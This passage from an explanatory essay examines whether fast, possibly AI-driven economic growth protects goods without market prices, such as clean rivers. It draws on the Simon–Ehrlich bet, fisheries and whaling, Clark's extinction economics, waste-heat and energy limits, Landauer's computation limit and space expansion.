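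His other reason was that governments often cause environmental problems. Geloso, writing for AIER, a free-market research institute, gives fuel subsidies as an example, citing estimates that ending them would cut greenhouse-gas emissions by 5 to 36 per cent. Even without the subsidies, drivers would still pay nothing for the damage their carbon emissions cause. Geloso also argues that these government failures vindicate Simon's free-market views, even though Simon would have lost the bet. But no trend could count against the theory if good trends are credited to markets and bad ones are blamed on governments.

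### What a price protects

James Salzman, a law professor and friend of Ehrlich's, argues in Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026) that the two bets should be considered together. A copper shortage raises the price of copper, so inventors can make money from a substitute, but no price rises when the climate warms or a species declines, so nobody earns more by solving those problems. Salzman says Ehrlich admitted to him that in 1980 he had not understood how well markets could bring commodity prices down.

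The distinction explains a good deal, but there are exceptions in both directions.

| | Stayed plentiful or recovered | Collapsed or kept getting worse |
|---|---|---|
| People buy and sell it | Copper, tin, tungsten | Newfoundland cod, passenger pigeons |
| It has no market price | The ozone layer (slowly), American bald eagles | The climate |

Unpriced goods have recovered when people warned of the harm and a government acted. The lower 48 American states had only 417 known nesting pairs of bald eagles in 1963. The government banned most uses of the pesticide DDT in 1972 and protected the birds by law, and by 2007 there were nearly 10,000 pairs. Sabin argues that the air also became cleaner partly because warnings from environmentalists like Ehrlich led to regulation, though Simon liked to cite cleaner air as evidence for optimism. A forecast of harm can therefore fail because people believed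 it and acted. Ignoring the next warning because an earlier forecast failed in this way would remove what prevented the harm.

Manufacturers would switch from copper to fibre optics to save money, whether or not they believed Ehrlich or had even heard of him. But when a good has no price, somebody has to notice its decline and persuade people to act, and the delays in making and enforcing laws apply.

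A resource with a price can still collapse, because the price may reward people for taking the last of it. Fishing fleets, most of them foreign, caught about 800,000 tonnes of northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador in 1968. Canada closed the fishery in 1992, after the stock had collapsed, and more than thirty years later allowed only a small fraction of the old catch. Cod had a price throughout. A mine owner who expects copper to become scarce can leave it in the ground and sell it later for more, but a fisherman who spared a cod left it for other boats to catch, because nobody owned the fish in the sea.

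Substitutes may not save the original good. Kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps during the nineteenth century, but whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth. Powered ships and explosive harpoons had made whales cheaper to catch, and inventors had found new uses for them, including margarine and soap. Many humpback populations recovered only after governments restricted and then banned commercial whaling. Fibre optics worked as a substitute for copper wire because people who bought the wire mostly wanted telephone calls. Anyone relying on substitution to protect an omitted good therefore has to ask whether people value the good itself or only something it provides.

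Even the owner of a living resource may not protect it. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in *Profit Maximization and the Extinction of Animal Species* (1973) that if animals reproduce slowly enough, their owner can make more money by killing them all and investing the proceeds. Suppose one company owned all the whales, their number could grow by at most 5 per cent a year, and their price and the cost of catching them stayed the same. The company would do better to keep a breeding stock if the interest rate were 3 per cent, but to kill and sell them all if it were 10 per cent.

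Economists generally expect faster growth to raise interest rates, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. If AI brought growth of 30 per cent a year and interest rates rose with it, the owner of a slow-growing forest or fishery would have a strong reason to sell it at once. The owner would keep it only if its price was rising fast enough to make up the difference, or if the law forbade the sale.

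## When physical limits bring back a fixed budget

An economy that grew by 30 per cent a year would run into physical limits within decades. Once its budget stopped growing, the degradation result would apply as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first stated it. The growth rate g would fall to zero and no longer offset reallocation, so spending on water treatment would shrink as fast as its share of the budget.

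### How long energy use can grow

Energy is the easiest limit to calculate. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) reports that world energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 19 terawatts (TW). Sunlight at the top of the atmosphere averages about 340 watts per square metre, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Incoming Sunlight*, or about 173,000 TW over the whole planet. That is roughly 9,100 times what people use.

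The physicist Tom Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), shows how quickly steady growth would use up this margin. He chose a growth rate for energy use of 2.3 per cent a year, which is close to the historical rate, because it makes energy use ten times larger every century. In about 400 years, energy use would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth. At 30 per cent a year, it would reach that level in about 35 years.

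Nuclear fusion could supply energy without sunlight, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate the resulting warming with a simple formula:

ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^¼ − 1

Here T₀ is Earth's current average temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C), Q is waste heat per square metre, S is the strength of sunlight on a surface facing the Sun (1,360 watts per square metre), and A is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects, about 0.3. Waste heat is now about 0.04 watts per square metre, while the greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7.

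The table applies the formula to energy use starting at 19 TW. It also includes how much power solar panels could supply if they covered all land and were 20 per cent efficient, as estimated in *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on Murphy's blog, Do the Math.

| Limit | Energy use | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms Earth by 1°C | 1,700 TW | 197 | 17 |
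| Solar panels cover all land | 7,000 TW | 260 | 23 |
| Waste heat warms Earth by 6°C | 10,400 TW | 277 | 24 |
| Waste heat warms Earth by 12°C | 21,500 TW | 309 | 27 |
| Waste heat warms Earth by 42°C | 87,900 TW | 371 | 32 |
| Energy use equals all sunlight reaching Earth | 173,000 TW | 401 | 35 |

Balbi and Lingam take the three higher temperatures from earlier research. Rapid warming of 6°C might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, 12°C could make large areas too hot for people to survive, and about 42°C could cause the planet to start losing its water to space. Their formula leaves out changes to the atmosphere that would probably add to the warming.

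Solar power heats the planet less than fusion would, because much of the sunlight that panels collect would have warmed the ground anyway. In the best case, it adds about 30 per cent as much heat as fusion for the same energy. It would then reach a given warming threshold, if it could reach it at all, about 50 years later than fusion at 2.3 per cent annual growth, but less than five years later at 30 per cent growth.

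Energy use also tends to grow more slowly than the economy. Over the past 75 years it rose sixfold while world output rose 14-fold. If that relationship held, an economy growing at 30 per cent a year would increase its energy use by about 20 per cent a year, and warming would reach 6°C in about 35 years instead of 24.

### Whether value can grow without energy

Murphy expects energy use to level off or fall long before it would boil the oceans, and argues that the economy must stop growing soon afterwards. The main reply is that people can pay for things that use little energy, such as counselling, art or better software, and can use energy more efficiently.

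Efficiency gains alone can't sustain growth for long. Resilience's *Galactic scale energy Part 2* (2011), a reprint of another of Murphy's posts, estimates that society might double its overall efficiency before reaching theoretical and engineering limits. Power stations and car engines use about two-thirds of the energy, and the laws of thermodynamics prevent them from becoming much more efficient. Even a fourfold gain would support only 61 years of growth at 2.3 per cent, or about five years at 30 per cent.

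The rest of the growth would have to come from activities that need almost no energy. Suppose physical goods make up half of the economy when their supply stops growing. If the economy then grows tenfold at unchanged prices, their share falls to 5 per cent, and another tenfold increase reduces it to 0.5 per cent. Murphy finds it absurd that food and energy could become almost free when everyone needs them and nobody can produce more. He argues that one person could then buy the entire supply and raise the price, so the physical share must stop falling at some point. If it stops at 25 per cent, as in his illustration, the economy can at most double after physical growth ends.

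The economist Noah Smith replied on his blog, Noahpinion, that air is essential, finite and free, and nobody corners the market in it. A speculator who tried would drive up the price as he bought and probably lose money when he sold. This is a good answer to the story about one buyer, but air is free because there is more of it than people want to use, whereas energy at its physical limit would be scarce.

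Murphy's conclusion has a different problem, which is that prices can change. Suppose people spend 5 per cent of their income on energy, the supply is fixed, and income grows tenfold. Energy can keep its 5 per cent share if its price also rises tenfold. In general, if a fixed supply of energy keeps a fixed share of spending, its price has to rise at the same rate as income. The rest of the economy can then still grow without energy becoming cheap.

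So a minimum share of spending doesn't by itself stop growth. Output approaches a ceiling only if the elasticity of substitution between energy and other things is below 1. Murphy's point that nobody can do without food and heat is a reason to expect an elasticity below 1, at least once people have made the easy cuts in energy use.

Even if growth continues, it may not help goods that need energy. Suppose the town's incomes rise tenfold because people value better virtual worlds, while the price of energy also rises tenfold. If energy is the treatment plant's only cost and the town still spends the same share of its income on treatment, it gets the same amount of clean water as before, so the river's budget is effectively fixed even though GDP is still rising.

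### Whether quality can improve without end

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, applies the same reasoning to the economy as a whole. He calculates that 2 per cent annual growth would make the economy about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times larger in 8,200 years. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. An economy that doubled every year would reach that point within about 250 years, and one growing at 30 per cent a year would reach it in about 620.

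Some readers objected that quality of life could keep rising without more matter. In reply, Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. He then imagines one person for every atom in the galaxy, each living a year in which every second is that good. At 2 per cent annual growth, the economy would have to produce that much value after about 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to be about 20 billion times better still.

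This argument makes endless growth in quality look very unlikely, though Karnofsky accepts that it isn't a proof, because nobody knows how valuable an experience could be. He thinks a society that understood what people value well enough to keep improving the quality of their experiences would quickly arrange matter in nearly the best possible way, and then have little left to gain.

Demand could run out before growth reaches physical limits. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that rich people also have only 24 hours in a day, so someone with a garage full of cars can't enjoy each new one as much as the first. Smith expects growth to end when people are satisfied, perhaps because they have used technology to change their own desires. If they changed their desires so that they no longer minded a dirty river, they wouldn't see the pollution as a loss, but growth would not have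 protected the clean water they originally wanted.

### The limits of computation

Virtual goods and AI systems need energy too, because computation produces heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Current chips are far from that limit. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ simple arithmetic operations a second on 700 watts, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If every operation erases 1,000 bits, which is only a rough assumption, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum energy. If efficiency keeps doubling about every 23 months, as it has recently, chips would reach the limit in about 34 years. Conventional transistors will probably stop improving well before then,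 because they need much more than the minimum energy to switch reliably.

If the entire economy were computation on a fixed energy supply, a 240,000-fold improvement would support 2.3 per cent growth for about 545 years, or 30 per cent growth for about 47. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that could reverse its steps might use less energy. Such a computer would still have to correct errors, which erases information, and nobody has built a practical one on a large scale.

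### Why space does not restore exponential growth

Moving industry into space would keep its waste heat off the Earth and give it far more sunlight. But Murphy calculates that if energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would reach the Sun's entire output in about 1,300 years. At 30 per cent a year, that would take about 117 years. Using the output of all 100 billion stars in the galaxy would take another 1,100 years at the slower rate and less than 100 at the faster one, but light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

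When settlers spread out in every direction at a constant speed, the volume they can reach grows with the cube of time. If resources are spread evenly, the amount within reach grows at a rate of 3/t after t years, which is 3 per cent a year after a century and 0.3 per cent after a millennium. Faster ships reach a larger region, but the percentage growth rate at any date is the same. Since the galaxy is a fairly thin disc, growth eventually slows further, to about 2/t.

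Cubic growth has no fixed limit, but it eventually fails to offset any steady percentage decline in a good's share of the budget. If treatment's share falls by 1 per cent a year, spending on treatment rises for only about the first 300 years and then falls. Resources around distant stars would also do little for people who live beside a river on Earth.

### This decade's shortages

The shortages that now hold back AI are much easier to overcome. Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* reports that data centres already use 30 to 40 per cent of the electricity in some regional markets, and that their consumption is growing by about 25 per cent a year. In a market where they use 35 per cent, that growth would raise total electricity demand by almost 9 per cent in a year, even if everyone else's use stayed the same. By comparison, world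 electricity demand grew by only 3 per cent in 2025.

Solar generation grew by about 30 per cent in the same year, but the consultancy Kearney warns in the Energy Institute's review that grids and storage are not keeping up. Chip factories take years to build, and a new power line can take longer because of permits and objections. Such shortages can delay rapid growth by years, perhaps decades, but people can end them by building more. World energy use could rise 89-fold before waste heat alone warmed the planet by 1°C.

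While it lasts, a bottleneck can help or harm a good that the AI's objective omits. A shortage of chips slows growth, but it also slows the AI systems that shift resources towards their objectives. A shortage of builders or electricity may stop a town from expanding its treatment plant without stopping the factory's AI from cutting the old plant's budget.

### What faster growth does to the timing

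Smith objects that nobody bases economic decisions on what will happen in 400 years, which is a fair reply to Murphy at ordinary growth rates. At 30 per cent growth, however, energy use would reach the 6°C threshold in 24 years, less time than the United States took to ban leaded petrol.

Faster growth brings the gains forward without making them larger. Suppose the budget grows in step with energy use until waste heat reaches the 6°C threshold, then stops at about 550 times its original size. If treatment's share falls by 1 per cent a year throughout, spending on treatment returns to its starting level after about 630 years, whether the budget took 277 years or 24 to reach its limit. But if AI makes the share fall by 10 per cent a year while the economy grows at 30 per cent, spending on treatment peaks at about 44 times its starting level and falls back to that starting level after 60 years.

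Protection is also easiest to agree on while the economy is growing. Murphy notes that growth lets a society avoid arguing over how to divide what it has, because everyone can get more. Suppose a new discharge limit cuts the factory's output by a tenth. At 30 per cent growth, output recovers in about five months, and at 2.3 per cent in under five years. After growth ends, the loss is permanent, and the owners have much more reason to fight the limit.
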